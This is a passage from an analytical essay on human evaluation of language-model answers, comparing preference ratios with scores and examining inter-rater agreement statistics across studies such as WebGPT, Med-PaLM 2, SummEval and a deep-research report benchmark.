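The results for distances between cities need more caution. In the 2014 paper, workers who gave numbers put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, which made this task look like the strongest case for comparisons. The 2015 paper changed that figure to 20% but kept the original result for combined judgments, in which scores had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the true distances. A correlation that low means about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order, which fits the old error rate much better than the new one.

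Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one. For factual accuracy, a team could use answers whose errors experts have already counted. A small trial can show that one method is much worse, but it can't show which side of the 0.8 threshold a close case falls on. Suppose preferences derived from scores pick the more accurate answer 80% of the time in the trial. At the threshold, direct comparisons would pick it about 85% of the time, and the team would need about 760 judgments of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

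### When the scale is too coarse

Everything so far assumes that a score can record small differences. A three-point scale can't, and this changes the threshold.

Suppose a judge perceives the quality of answer A as 2.1 and of answer B as 2.3, and rounds to the nearest whole number. If the judge is perfectly consistent, both answers always get a 2, and averaging more scores won't reveal the gap. Some noise helps, because B then gets a 3 more often than A does. If the judge's perceptions vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average scores are 2.10 and 2.29, which preserves almost all of the difference. But rounding also adds noise, so direct comparison is better if its noise is below 0.93 times the noise in the judge's perceived difference, rather than 0.8 times.

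Scoring has more trouble at the top of the scale. If the judge perceives the answers as 2.9 and 3.3, with the same noise as before, most scores for both are 3, and the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.16. Direct comparison would then do better even with up to 1.3 times the noise. Something similar happened on CNN/DailyMail, where most summaries got a 4 or a 5 and best-worst scaling did much better. On XSum the scores were more spread out, and the advantage disappeared.

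Most differences between scores on a three-point scale are zero or one point, so converting the scores to preferences loses little information beyond what rounding has already removed. The penalty of 1.57 therefore hardly applies to Su and colleagues' preferences, if they did derive them from their three-point scores.

Judges can also compare two answers and say how large the difference is. Belz and Kow's judges moved a slider toward the better text, and moved it further for a stronger preference. Tang and colleagues' workers rated the distance between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale, which raised alpha on CNN/DailyMail from 0.16 to 0.29 and split-half reliability from 0.88 to 0.92. If judges can report the size of a difference accurately, this method avoids the information loss from recording only the winner, and it improves on scores as long as it is less noisy than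 subtracting one score from another. But some judges may report larger differences than others, as they can with scores, so a researcher has to check that a few people with strong opinions don't decide the result.

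## Why correctness scores vary more than fluency scores

Su and colleagues recommend preference ratios for factual accuracy in particular because they think facts are harder to judge than fluency. Their appendix has one table showing how much judges agreed about which answer was better and another showing the variance of the scores.

### Agreement on preferences

The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappas:

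| Comparison | Fluency | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBG and FiD | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| RBG's evidence component, with and without | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| RBG's extra training, with and without | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Judges agreed most about fluency in all three comparisons. When they compared RBG with FiD, they agreed less about relevance than about correctness. But in the other two comparisons, where the systems differed by only one component, their agreement on correctness was barely better than chance.

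On correctness, 45% of verdicts favored the version with the evidence component, 25% favored the version without it, and 30% were ties. Two judges choosing at random in those proportions would agree on about 36% of questions. A kappa of 0.06 means that the actual judges agreed on about 39%. For RBG and FiD, the same calculation gives agreement of very roughly 74%, against 50% by chance.

Su and colleagues suggest that judges agreed more about RBG and FiD because RBG had both improvements, which made the difference easier to see. This is plausible, since Tang and colleagues also found scores less reliable when systems were nearly equal, in their study of news summaries. But agreement depends on how visibly the two answers to each question differ, and they can differ clearly even when the systems are equal overall. In the comparison that tested the extra training, judges preferred one version's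 fluency in 43% of cases and the other's in 40%, yet kappa was 0.62, probably because each version wrote the clearly better answer to some questions.

The overall result can be informative even when agreement about individual answers is low. The percentages for the evidence component are consistent with 150 judgments (three judges for each of 50 questions), of which about 67 favored the version with the component and 38 the version without it. If the judgments were independent, as a kappa near zero suggests they nearly were, a fair coin would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. So the judges may well have identified the more accurate system, even though one judge's verdict on a pair of answers is almost no help in predicting another's.

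The table covers only preferences, so it can't show that they are better than scores. If anything, a kappa of 0.06 is a reason to be wary of preferences when systems are close. The researchers also had the scores, so they could have calculated agreement for both.

### What makes scores vary

The second table gives the variance of the scores for RBG and three reduced versions of it:

| System | Fluency | Relevance | Correctness |
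|---|---|---|---|
| RBG | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Without the evidence component | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Without the extra training | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Without either | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The last row may describe FiD itself, since the version without either part has exactly the same automatic scores as FiD.

Correctness varied most and fluency least for all four systems. Su and colleagues call this natural, because correctness is difficult to judge. But scores also vary when the answers really differ, however well people judge them. If every judge scores every answer, the variance has three parts:

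score variance = differences between answers + differences between judges' offsets + leftover disagreement

The offsets reflect how harsh or generous each judge is. The remaining disagreement comes from everything else, such as a judge missing an error or considering a particular error more serious than the other judges do.

Here is an invented example in which three judges score four answers from 1 to 3. Each cell gives the three judges' scores in the same order:

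| Quality | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Variance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fluency | 2, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.19 | −0.33 |

The correctness scores have more than five times the variance of the fluency scores, but the judges agree perfectly about correctness, so all of that variance comes from differences between the answers. The three judges give the same average fluency score, so none is more lenient overall, but their disagreements about individual answers account for 89% of the variance in fluency.

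Real answers may follow a milder version of this pattern. A language model tends to write everything with similar fluency but gets some facts right and invents others. The answer about Cabo de Hornos, for example, got 3 for fluency and 1 for correctness. Correctness scores would therefore vary more than fluency scores even if judges always agreed.

Large differences between answers also make agreement look better. When alpha treats the steps of the scale as equal, it is roughly the share of the variance that comes from differences between answers. Suppose disagreement of all kinds contributes 0.20 to the variance. Alpha is then about 0.6 if differences between answers contribute 0.30, but about 0.2 if they contribute only 0.05, even though the judges disagree just as much in both cases.

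### Scores near the top of the scale

Fluency scores also had less room to vary. RBG averaged 2.70 out of 3 for fluency, so most of its scores must have been 3s. Judges can't score an answer above 3, however fluent it is, which creates a ceiling effect. On a scale from 1 to 3, the largest possible variance for a mean of m is (m − 1) × (3 − m), which gives 0.51 for RBG's fluency, 0.75 for its relevance and 0.83 for its correctness.

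Whole-number scores with a mean of 2.70 also have a minimum variance. They are closest together when 70% are 3s and 30% are 2s, which gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Su and colleagues report 0.14, which is too low to be the variance of the individual scores behind that mean, so it must come from a different set of ratings or from some kind of averaging.

Judges seem to have compared the full RBG system only with FiD. The paper's section on what each component contributes describes the other two comparisons as starting from the version with neither component and adding one of them. Averaging is therefore a more likely explanation than a different set of ratings from judges scoring RBG again, although a different set with a mean of 2.83 or more would allow a variance of 0.14.

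The researchers may have averaged the three judges' scores for each answer and then calculated the variance of those averages. Averaging would remove about two thirds of the variance due to disagreement between judges but keep all of the variance due to differences between answers. In that case, the variances in the table mainly reflect differences between answers and are poor evidence that judges found correctness difficult to judge.

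They could instead have calculated the variance among the three scores for each answer and averaged the results, which would measure only disagreement between judges. But then the 0.64 for correctness in the last row would mean that judges' scores for the same answer varied almost as much as numbers picked at random from 1, 2 and 3, which have a variance of 0.67. That is hard to believe of people who looked up the facts. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, so the variances are weak evidence for any claim about noise.

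### When nearly every verdict is the same

Kappa can also mislead. In *MARCH*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) built a collection of ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer. To check its quality, they had people judge whether each long answer matched the two short answers it was meant to combine. The judges agreed 98.9% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.006.

Park and colleagues attribute this to the prevalence effect, in which kappa falls because nearly all the verdicts are the same. The paper describes five judges, but its figures match three judges checking 60 answers and casting one "no" in 180 votes. People voting at random in that proportion would also agree 98.9% of the time, so there is almost no room for the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures.

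The judges also checked whether the researchers' rewritten questions cleared up the ambiguity. They again agreed 98.9% of the time, but this time kappa was 0.851. These figures match one lone "no" vote plus two items that all three judges rejected. Two unanimous rejections are enough to account for the whole difference. (The main text of the paper gives a kappa of 0.95 for what appears to be the same check of the long answers, without explaining why it differs from the appendix.)

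Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, found the same effect in judgments of whether chatbot replies were understandable. People agreed 99% of the time, but alpha was −0.01, while Randolph's kappa, which treats every verdict as equally likely by chance, was 0.96. They think Randolph's kappa fits better when people overwhelmingly prefer one system and the researcher only wants to know which. When rare scores matter to the conclusion, they favor Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

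In a check of factual accuracy, the rare verdict is often "false", which matters most. A kappa near zero for such a check means that the data contain little evidence that the judges would recognize the same false answers, even if they agreed on most answers. Researchers should therefore report how many times judges gave each verdict, as well as percentage agreement and kappa.

The prevalence effect doesn't explain the low agreement on correctness in Su and colleagues' study. The verdicts were spread fairly evenly between the two versions and ties where kappa fell to 0.06 and 0.08. In the comparison of RBG and FiD, fluency had the highest kappa even though 62% of the fluency verdicts were ties.

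### Other studies put the qualities in a different order

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected one of the most widely used sets of human judgments about summaries. The summaries covered 100 news articles, and three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. Consistency meant that the article supported every statement in the summary. Relevance meant including the important content and leaving out the rest.

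Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, calculated alpha separately for each quality. Agreement was again higher for fluency (0.59) than for relevance (0.40), but this time the experts agreed most about factual consistency (0.80).

These figures probably overstate how much the experts agreed independently. After a first round, Fabbri and colleagues asked them to review scores that differed by more than two points, and let them see each other's scores as they did. Overall alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some experts may have corrected real mistakes, but others may have just moved their scores closer to their colleagues' scores.

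Judges could also agree more easily on consistency because the differences between summaries were large, with a few clearly faulty and many faultless. Most systems averaged more than 4.8 out of 5 for consistency, partly because several copied sentences straight from the article, while two averaged below 3.5.

Which qualities experts agree on more also depends on the statistic. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) compared the same experts using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two people rank items. The correlations between experts were 0.40 to 0.63 for fluency and 0.69 to 0.81 for relevance and coherence, so agreement was now higher for relevance than for fluency. One possible reason is that some experts ranked the summaries for relevance much as the others did but scored them lower throughout, which would reduce alpha but not tau. Such harshness can't have made much difference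 for consistency, where alpha was already 0.80.

Crowd workers agreed about equally on every quality, with alphas between 0.48 and 0.51. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the workers let their overall impression of a summary affect every score instead of judging each quality separately. One summary was factually correct but repeated words, as in "camera camera camera". On average, the experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Across all the summaries, the crowd's average scores barely correlated with the experts', although the crowd workers had agreed with each other more than the experts did in their first round.

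*SummEval* is not the only collection in which judges agreed most about facts. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three people rated summaries of opinions from reviews. "Faithfulness" here again means support from the source:

| What people judged | Fluency | Relevance | Correctness or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBG and FiD (preferences) | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| RBG's evidence component (preferences) | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
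| RBG's extra training (preferences) | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| News summaries, experts (scores) | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Opinion summaries, first round (scores) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Opinion summaries, second round (scores) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The figures are comparable only within a row, because the first three rows contain kappas for preferences and the others contain alphas for scores. Agreement is higher for fluency than for relevance in every row. Agreement on factual quality is lower than agreement on fluency in all the rows about long answers and higher in all the rows about summaries.

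The most likely explanation is that judges of summaries had the evidence in front of them. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) also reports that faithfulness was among the qualities judges agreed on most, and attributes this to their being able to check product information. Su and colleagues' judges had to search Wikipedia and the rest of the web. Two careful judges could find different pages, or one could give up before finding the page that exposed an error.

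But the studies also differ in what judges had to tell apart. A preference depends only on the difference between two answers to the same question, and RBG and its reduced versions generated their answers from passages retrieved by the same kind of search. An error that both answers repeat can't help a judge choose between them. With scores, by contrast, every difference between a good summary and a bad one helps judges agree. None of these studies measured agreement on both scores and preferences for the same long answers, so it isn't clear how much each explanation contributes.

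Agreement can also be low when judges have a document to check against. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated answers about companies' financial reports. They agreed more about relevance and factual accuracy than about clarity and completeness, but even for relevance, alpha was never above 0.125. The researchers calculated alpha separately for each language model, so differences between the models couldn't raise it. Average relevance scores were mostly around 4 out of 5, which suggests that the answers from any one model may not have differed much.

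If judges disagree on correctness mainly because of how they search for evidence, a team could improve agreement by giving them all the same sources. The judges would then be judging whether the sources support the text, so the team would also have to make sure the sources are accurate.

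## What evaluations of web-based and long-form answers found

When Su and colleagues recommend preference ratios, they cite two earlier evaluations as precedents, one by Krishna and colleagues and one by Nakano and colleagues. Both asked people to compare two answers directly, but they gave those people very different means of checking facts. Three later evaluations hired specialists. The table shows how the five differed:

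| Judges | What they could check answers against | Time per pair | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 volunteers (2021) | Search engines | 2 minutes | Not reported |
| 56 contractors, for WebGPT (2021) | References attached to each answer | 10 minutes | 73%, with half credit if only one judge saw a tie |
| 13 experts in seven fields (2023) | Their own knowledge | 15 to 30 minutes | Kappa of 0.40 to 0.65 |
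| 15 physicians, for Med-PaLM 2 (2023) | Their medical training | Not reported | Not measured for comparisons |
| 5 experts, mostly computer scientists (2026) | The reports' own citations | 15 to 17 minutes | 55.0%, with no credit if only one judge saw a tie |

### Two minutes with a search engine

Krishna and colleagues took their questions from ELI5, a collection based on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Their system retrieved passages from Wikipedia and wrote answers that averaged 187 words. The volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, saw two answers in random order and could declare a tie. They were free to use search engines, although the researchers suggested sticking to Wikipedia.

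Two minutes leaves little time for checking. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, reading two answers of that length takes about a minute and a half, and the volunteers also had up to three questions to answer about each pair. In interviews afterwards, they said they often didn't know the topics and that specialists would judge correctness better. They had particular trouble with answers that were partly correct and then contradicted or repeated themselves.

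The researchers tested two versions of the system, which differed in how freely the model picked less likely words. These are the results on correctness:

| First answer | Second answer | Prefer first | Prefer second | Tie | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter version | Human-written | 2% | 76% | 22% | 86 |
| Freer version | Human-written | 6% | 72% | 22% | 108 |
| Stricter version | Freer version | 30% | 37% | 33% | 157 |
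| Freer version | Freer version with random passages | 28% | 35% | 37% | 82 |

The human-written answers beat the stricter version by 65 judgments to 2, a margin too large to be chance. But the volunteers also found the human answers more coherent, by 71% to 7%, and the question about correctness covered whether an answer made sense. A volunteer who didn't know the topic could have picked the human answer because the other one rambled, so we can't tell how much of the 76% reflects factual accuracy.

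The two versions of the system were much closer. The freer one won by 58 to 47, and a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The same volunteers found it more coherent, by 79 to 42 (p = 0.001). The versions may have been equally accurate, or perhaps the volunteers couldn't tell them apart on accuracy in two minutes; the preference ratio would be near 50% in either case. By Lee's rule of thumb, 105 decisive judgments give a 90% chance of detecting a lead only if the better version wins about 66% of them.

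This ambiguity also affects the last row of the table. Krishna and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia, and the volunteers saw little difference in the answers. The researchers concluded that the model was ignoring its passages. The comparisons alone don't establish this, because the retrieved passages might have improved accuracy in ways that the volunteers missed. The researchers' count of shared words is much more convincing, since the answers had almost as much overlap with the retrieved passages when the model hadn't seen them as when it had.

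The volunteers mentioned that both answers were very good in some pairs and very poor in others. For this reason, Krishna and colleagues say that comparisons provide no absolute measure of quality.

### Checking claims against references

WebGPT attached references to its answers, in the form of passages that it had copied from web pages while browsing. In the main evaluation, contractors followed a procedure with seven steps:

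1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or nobody should answer it.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy those references are.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well supported and how relevant it is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of what they say, and coherence.
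7. Weigh everything up and choose one of five options for overall usefulness, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better".

As designed, the procedure therefore includes something like claim-level checking before the final comparison. For most of the project, however, contractors had to complete every step in only 10% of tasks, and in the rest only the final comparison was compulsory. The paper doesn't report how often contractors skipped the claim-level steps. The team collected 21,548 comparisons, most of them for training, which would have taken about 3,600 hours at ten minutes each.

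Contractors judged whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to check independently whether claims were true, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be "difficult and subjective". Many claims are technical or vague, and it is easier to write clear rules for checking a claim against a source than for checking it against the world. Nakano and colleagues say that judges also agree more often when they check claims against sources. That is plausible, but the researchers give no agreement figure for judges without references. They acknowledge that the procedure rewards a system for choosing references that judges will find convincing, even if those references are not a fair sample of the evidence.

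Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of the two called a tie. Under that rule, people who chose at random would agree about 50% of the time, or slightly more if ties were common. The 73% therefore corresponds to a kappa between 0.4 and 0.5.

The paper's two best-known results are preference ratios for overall usefulness, and both count a tie as half a win. In the first, judges following the seven-step procedure preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browser. In the second, judges preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time over the highest-voted answers on Reddit. The researchers hired new contractors for this comparison, gave them brief instructions and removed WebGPT's citations, since Reddit answers rarely have any. These contractors had to look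 facts up themselves, so they judged whether claims were true, while the first group judged whether the cited sources supported them. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the first result, partly because judges without references often need expertise to check facts, even with a search engine.

Neither percentage measures factual accuracy alone. Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT was about as accurate as the people using its browser. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) later analyzed comparisons between human answers and WebGPT's in which judges had picked a winner. The human answer won 70% of 496 comparisons on coherence but only 52% of 149 on factual accuracy, so the coherence result was a poor guide to the accuracy result.

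Nakano and colleagues contrast their 69% with the 23% that Krishna and colleagues' best system achieved against human answers from ELI5. WebGPT was surely the better system, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Krishna and colleagues compared their system's answers with the longest human answer to each question rather than the one with the most votes, and the judges and their instructions also differed.

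WebGPT also has an absolute result, from TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. People judged 75% of its answers true, and 54% both true and informative. The other 21% were true but uninformative, a category that includes "I have no comment". They therefore judged a quarter of the answers false, which can't be calculated from the 56% and 69% preference rates. This result is limited because the questions are adversarial and the researchers cut each answer to 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, so judges never saw most of what WebGPT might say in a long answer.

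Neither of these studies tested comparisons against scores. Krishna and colleagues collected only comparisons, and WebGPT's results on TruthfulQA come from different questions. Nakano and colleagues say they relied on human comparisons because Krishna and colleagues had shown that ROUGE-L was not a meaningful measure. That is a good reason to ask people instead of counting shared words, but it doesn't bear on whether they should compare answers or score them. The two studies are precedents for using preference ratios, but they are not evidence that preference ratios are less noisy.

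### Experts who know the subject

Xu and colleagues object that the judges in both studies lacked the knowledge to assess correctness. They overstate the problem when they say that Krishna and colleagues' volunteers had no access to outside information, because the volunteers could search. But the volunteers themselves had reported much the same difficulty in assessing correctness.

Xu and colleagues hired 13 freelancers with at least a bachelor's degree in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. In 75 pairs, one answer came from a person and the other from a version of GPT-3, and in the other 65 both came from people. The experts made 260 judgments, each time choosing the better answer overall and writing a paragraph explaining why.

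Four fields had more than one expert. Kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history, with 20 pairs in each field. Overall, two experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time. This is a little higher than the 73% for WebGPT's contractors, but the experts had only two options, so the figures are not quite comparable.

Xu and colleagues then read 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 that WebGPT's contractors had written. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of theirs and contractors in 20. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for contractors. Contractors cared more about whether an answer was concise and specific, which people can judge without knowing the subject. In both groups, though, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

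This comparison is weaker because the groups read different answers to different questions, and because the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. Still, someone outside the field would have trouble making some of the experts' comments. One expert rejected an answer about blood clots because it implied that blood thinners break clots down, which they don't.

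Another expert compared two explanations of why people go bald on top. The expert preferred the one that gave hormonal and environmental causes to the one that gave only a hormonal cause, but added that both left out genetics. A table of preferences would record which answer won but not that the expert considered it incomplete.

Preferences also varied widely between fields. With each field weighted equally, experts preferred GPT-3's answer to the human one in 61.8% of cases. But they preferred it in only 11 of 45 judgments in history, while the one law expert preferred it in 9 of 10. The history questions and their human answers were longer and more complex. If our team's two systems have different strengths, the preference ratio between them could depend heavily on which subjects we include.

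Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop asking for an overall preference and ask about qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately. Their evidence fits that advice, since experts who agreed about the facts could still disagree about how much weight to give them. But the study collected only overall preferences, so we don't know whether the experts would have agreed more about accuracy alone.

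### Physicians who scored and compared

Of these five evaluations, only that of Med-PaLM 2 had judges both score and compare answers in a way that tests the two methods against each other. The methods seemed to disagree, as discussed in the case for preference ratios. Physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine qualities when they compared answers, but not when they scored a much smaller set. The journal version of the paper, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), describes the scores as "largely underpowered", meaning that 140 questions were too few to detect differences of the size observed, so the scores didn't contradict the comparisons.

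The ninth quality matters most here because it was the only one for which the physicians judging the answers were explicitly asked to look for inaccurate content. They had to say which answer contained more content that it shouldn't, "either because it is inaccurate or irrelevant", and Med-PaLM 2's answers did worse than answers written by physicians. The other eight questions covered such things as medical consensus, recall of knowledge and possible harm.

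Length may explain how Med-PaLM 2 could win on consensus and lose on unwanted content. On the smaller set of questions, its median answer was 794 characters long and the physicians' was 338. A longer answer has more room for both correct facts and mistakes. As with the invented answers of 20 and 5 claims, which source looks more accurate depends on whether judges are asked to look for what is right or what is wrong. Because the ninth question combines inaccuracy with irrelevance, we can't tell whether Med-PaLM 2 made more errors or just included unnecessary material.

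Singhal and colleagues used both preference judgments and individual ratings to compare Med-PaLM 2 with its predecessor, Med-PaLM, on 240 adversarial questions they had written to provoke harmful or biased answers. Both methods favored the newer system on every quality. For example, physicians who scored answers one at a time rated 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers as having a low risk of harm, against 79.4% for Med-PaLM. Because the systems differed widely and both methods detected it, the result doesn't show which method would be better at detecting a smaller difference.

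Med-PaLM 2 and Med-PaLM were closer on ordinary health questions. In the 2023 version of their paper, Singhal and colleagues reported that Med-PaLM 2 recalled incorrect knowledge less often when physicians scored answers (p < 0.05). In 2025 they corrected for the number of tests, and none of the differences in scores remained significant. When physicians compared the two systems' answers to more than a thousand questions, they said Med-PaLM 2 had more inaccurate or irrelevant content in 18.4% of cases and Med-PaLM did in 21.5%, which wasn't a significant difference either (p = 0.12).

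Three physicians scored each of the 140 answers, and their agreement was high, with kappas above 0.8 on ten of twelve questions and above 0.6 on the other two. But Singhal and colleagues didn't measure agreement on the comparisons, so this evaluation doesn't test the claim that judges are more consistent when they choose between answers than when they score them.

The journal version adds a small pilot with 20 questions that specialists had sent to a hospital's consultation service. Physicians ranked answers from Med-PaLM 2, generalists and specialists by usefulness. Specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to the generalists' 65% of the time, while generalists found the two about equally useful. Both groups judged the same answers, so a preference ratio depends on who is judging as well as on which answers are being compared. Specialists also rated each answer for harm and found 17 of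 Med-PaLM 2's answers harmless, compared with 19 of the generalists', a difference too small to support a conclusion.

### Ranking research reports

The most detailed evidence about what an overall preference measures comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI. Many teams now use a language model to score long research reports, then check those scores against human preferences. The researchers wanted to know how good a check this is. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions in which a language model gives each report four scores:

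- coverage, or how many of the expected points the report includes
- relevance, or how many of its paragraphs address the question
- citation recall, or the share of claims that their citations fully support
- citation precision, or the share of citations that support the claims they accompany

The last two measure support. None of the four measures whether a claim is true.

For each of 200 questions, two experts read three reports and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preferences, with ties allowed. Each expert spent 45 to 50 minutes per question, which adds up to at least 300 hours of work. Three reports form three pairs, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs.

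The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. Pairs in which one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner count as disagreements here. According to a footnote in the paper, giving half credit for those pairs raises agreement to 82.9%, but this is impossible. Even if all the remaining 45.0% of pairs were of that kind, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%.

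The 82.9% makes sense if the researchers instead gave full credit when only one expert called a tie. In that case, the experts picked opposite winners in 17.1% of pairs. More often, in 27.9% of pairs, they disagreed about whether either answer was better, with one calling a tie and the other picking a winner. Half credit would then give about 69%, slightly below the 73% for WebGPT's contractors under the same rule. If about a fifth of all verdicts were ties, the 55.0% exact agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.3.

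Agreement also depended on which of the six systems the judges were comparing. It was 73.1% when they compared the best system with the worst, and 55.3% when they compared the best two. Su and colleagues' judges also agreed more when the systems differed more. A published agreement figure therefore partly reflects the choice of systems, so including an obviously weak system will make the judges look more reliable.

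### Which system, which report

The researchers conclude that overall rankings are useful for checking which system is better but not for checking scores of individual reports. Here are the final rankings of the six systems:

| System | Experts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA-CS2-SFT | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
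| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The experts and the model put 11 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order. This is limited evidence of agreement, because two random rankings of six systems would match at least that well about 14% of the time. Three of the four mismatches involve Elicit. Without it, nine of the ten remaining pairs match, which would happen by chance only 4% of the time. But the researchers removed Elicit after noticing that it caused disagreements, so the 4% figure overstates the evidence for agreement.

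The researchers suspect that their own formatting caused the problem with Elicit. They had converted every report to the same format so that experts wouldn't favor a familiar layout, and this may have made Elicit's reports harder to read. If so, Elicit lost comparisons because of its presentation, even though the language model rated its content highly.

The model's scores matched the experts' preferences less closely for individual reports than for whole systems, with a Kendall's tau of 0.25 compared with 0.40. The model agreed with an expert on only 51.6% of pairs, but two experts agreed with each other on just 55.0%, so the model had little room to do better.

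### One overall choice and four qualities

In a second part of the study, experts also judged the four qualities separately, which increased the time needed to judge three reports to 90 minutes. They flagged irrelevant paragraphs, rated coverage on a five-point scale, and checked whether citations supported five to eight claims they considered central. They did this first for 20 benchmark questions in or near their own field, then for 25 questions they had written about topics they knew very well.

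The researchers converted the experts' judgments of each quality into derived preferences and compared them with the model's scores for that quality. They also compared the model's scores with the experts' overall rankings. These are the percentages of pairs on which the expert and the model gave the same verdict:

| Quality the model scored | Benchmark questions: overall ranking | Benchmark questions: same quality | Own questions: overall ranking | Own questions: same quality |
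|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

Agreement between the experts and the model on coverage more than doubled when the experts judged coverage itself. An expert's overall favorite was a poor guide to which report the model would score higher on coverage. Agreement on citations improved less, and agreement on citation precision hardly changed. With only 60 pairs in the first set and 75 in the second, differences of a few points mean little. The researchers think experts already consider citations when they form an overall preference, which would explain why asking separately helped less.

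The lesson for a team interested in factual accuracy is to ask about accuracy instead of inferring it from an overall choice. But this experiment is not a reason to prefer scores to comparisons, because two things changed at once. The experts judged specific qualities instead of giving an overall ranking, and they rated or checked each report separately instead of ranking the three. The researchers didn't ask them which of two reports had better-supported claims, so we can't tell how well a direct comparison on one quality would have worked.

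The separate judgments also help explain why experts disagreed about the overall ranking. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims. Two experts can agree about every strength and weakness of two reports and still prefer different ones, like Ana and Ben with their 25 claims.

The model agreed with experts' overall preferences 57.3% of the time on questions the experts had written themselves, compared with 65.0% on benchmark questions. The researchers think the model judges reports more like a general researcher than a specialist. They also showed experts 151 passages whose relevance the experts and the model had judged differently, with the model's reasons where it had given any. The experts kept their original answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they switched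 to the model's answer or called the difference subjective, though they switched less often on their own questions. Relevance is more a matter of opinion than truth is, but an expert's first judgment is evidently not a firm standard, even on a topic the expert knows well.

### When everyone checks the same claims

Experts had chosen which claims to check, and the model often chose others. In a follow-up, 15 scientists who worked on AI and language technology read 80 claims that the model had judged, along with excerpts from the cited sources. They agreed with the model 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. Without Elicit's claims, which the scientists often found confusing, the figures were 75% and 81%.

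The researchers attribute the improvement to matching the claims. This probably helped, but other things changed too. In the earlier test, the expert and the model each had three options, since either report could be better or the two could tie. Here they had only yes or no, which makes agreement by chance more likely. The judges were also different people.

In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the model accepted a claim that a person had rejected. By that count, the model's verdicts would put the share of fully supported claims about 20 percentage points higher than people's would. If the verdicts are inflated equally for every system, they could still rank the systems correctly. But a company that wanted to know what share of its system's claims are fully supported would get a figure that was much too high, and a preference ratio based on the same verdicts would not reveal the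 problem.

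## Whether the preferred answer is the more accurate one

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Agreement, kappa and split-half reliability measure reliability, so they can't show that the answers people prefer contain fewer errors.

A preference ratio can fail to reflect accuracy even if the judges are consistent. Judges asked which answer is better overall may care more about clarity or completeness than about a wrong date, and they may overlook errors even when asked which answer is more accurate. To test for either problem, researchers need answers with known errors.

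### Pairs with planted errors

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) created 100 pairs of such answers in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each question, typically five to eight sentences long. Then they changed one to three facts in one of the answers, such as a name, a number or a date, and tried to keep the style the same. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer.

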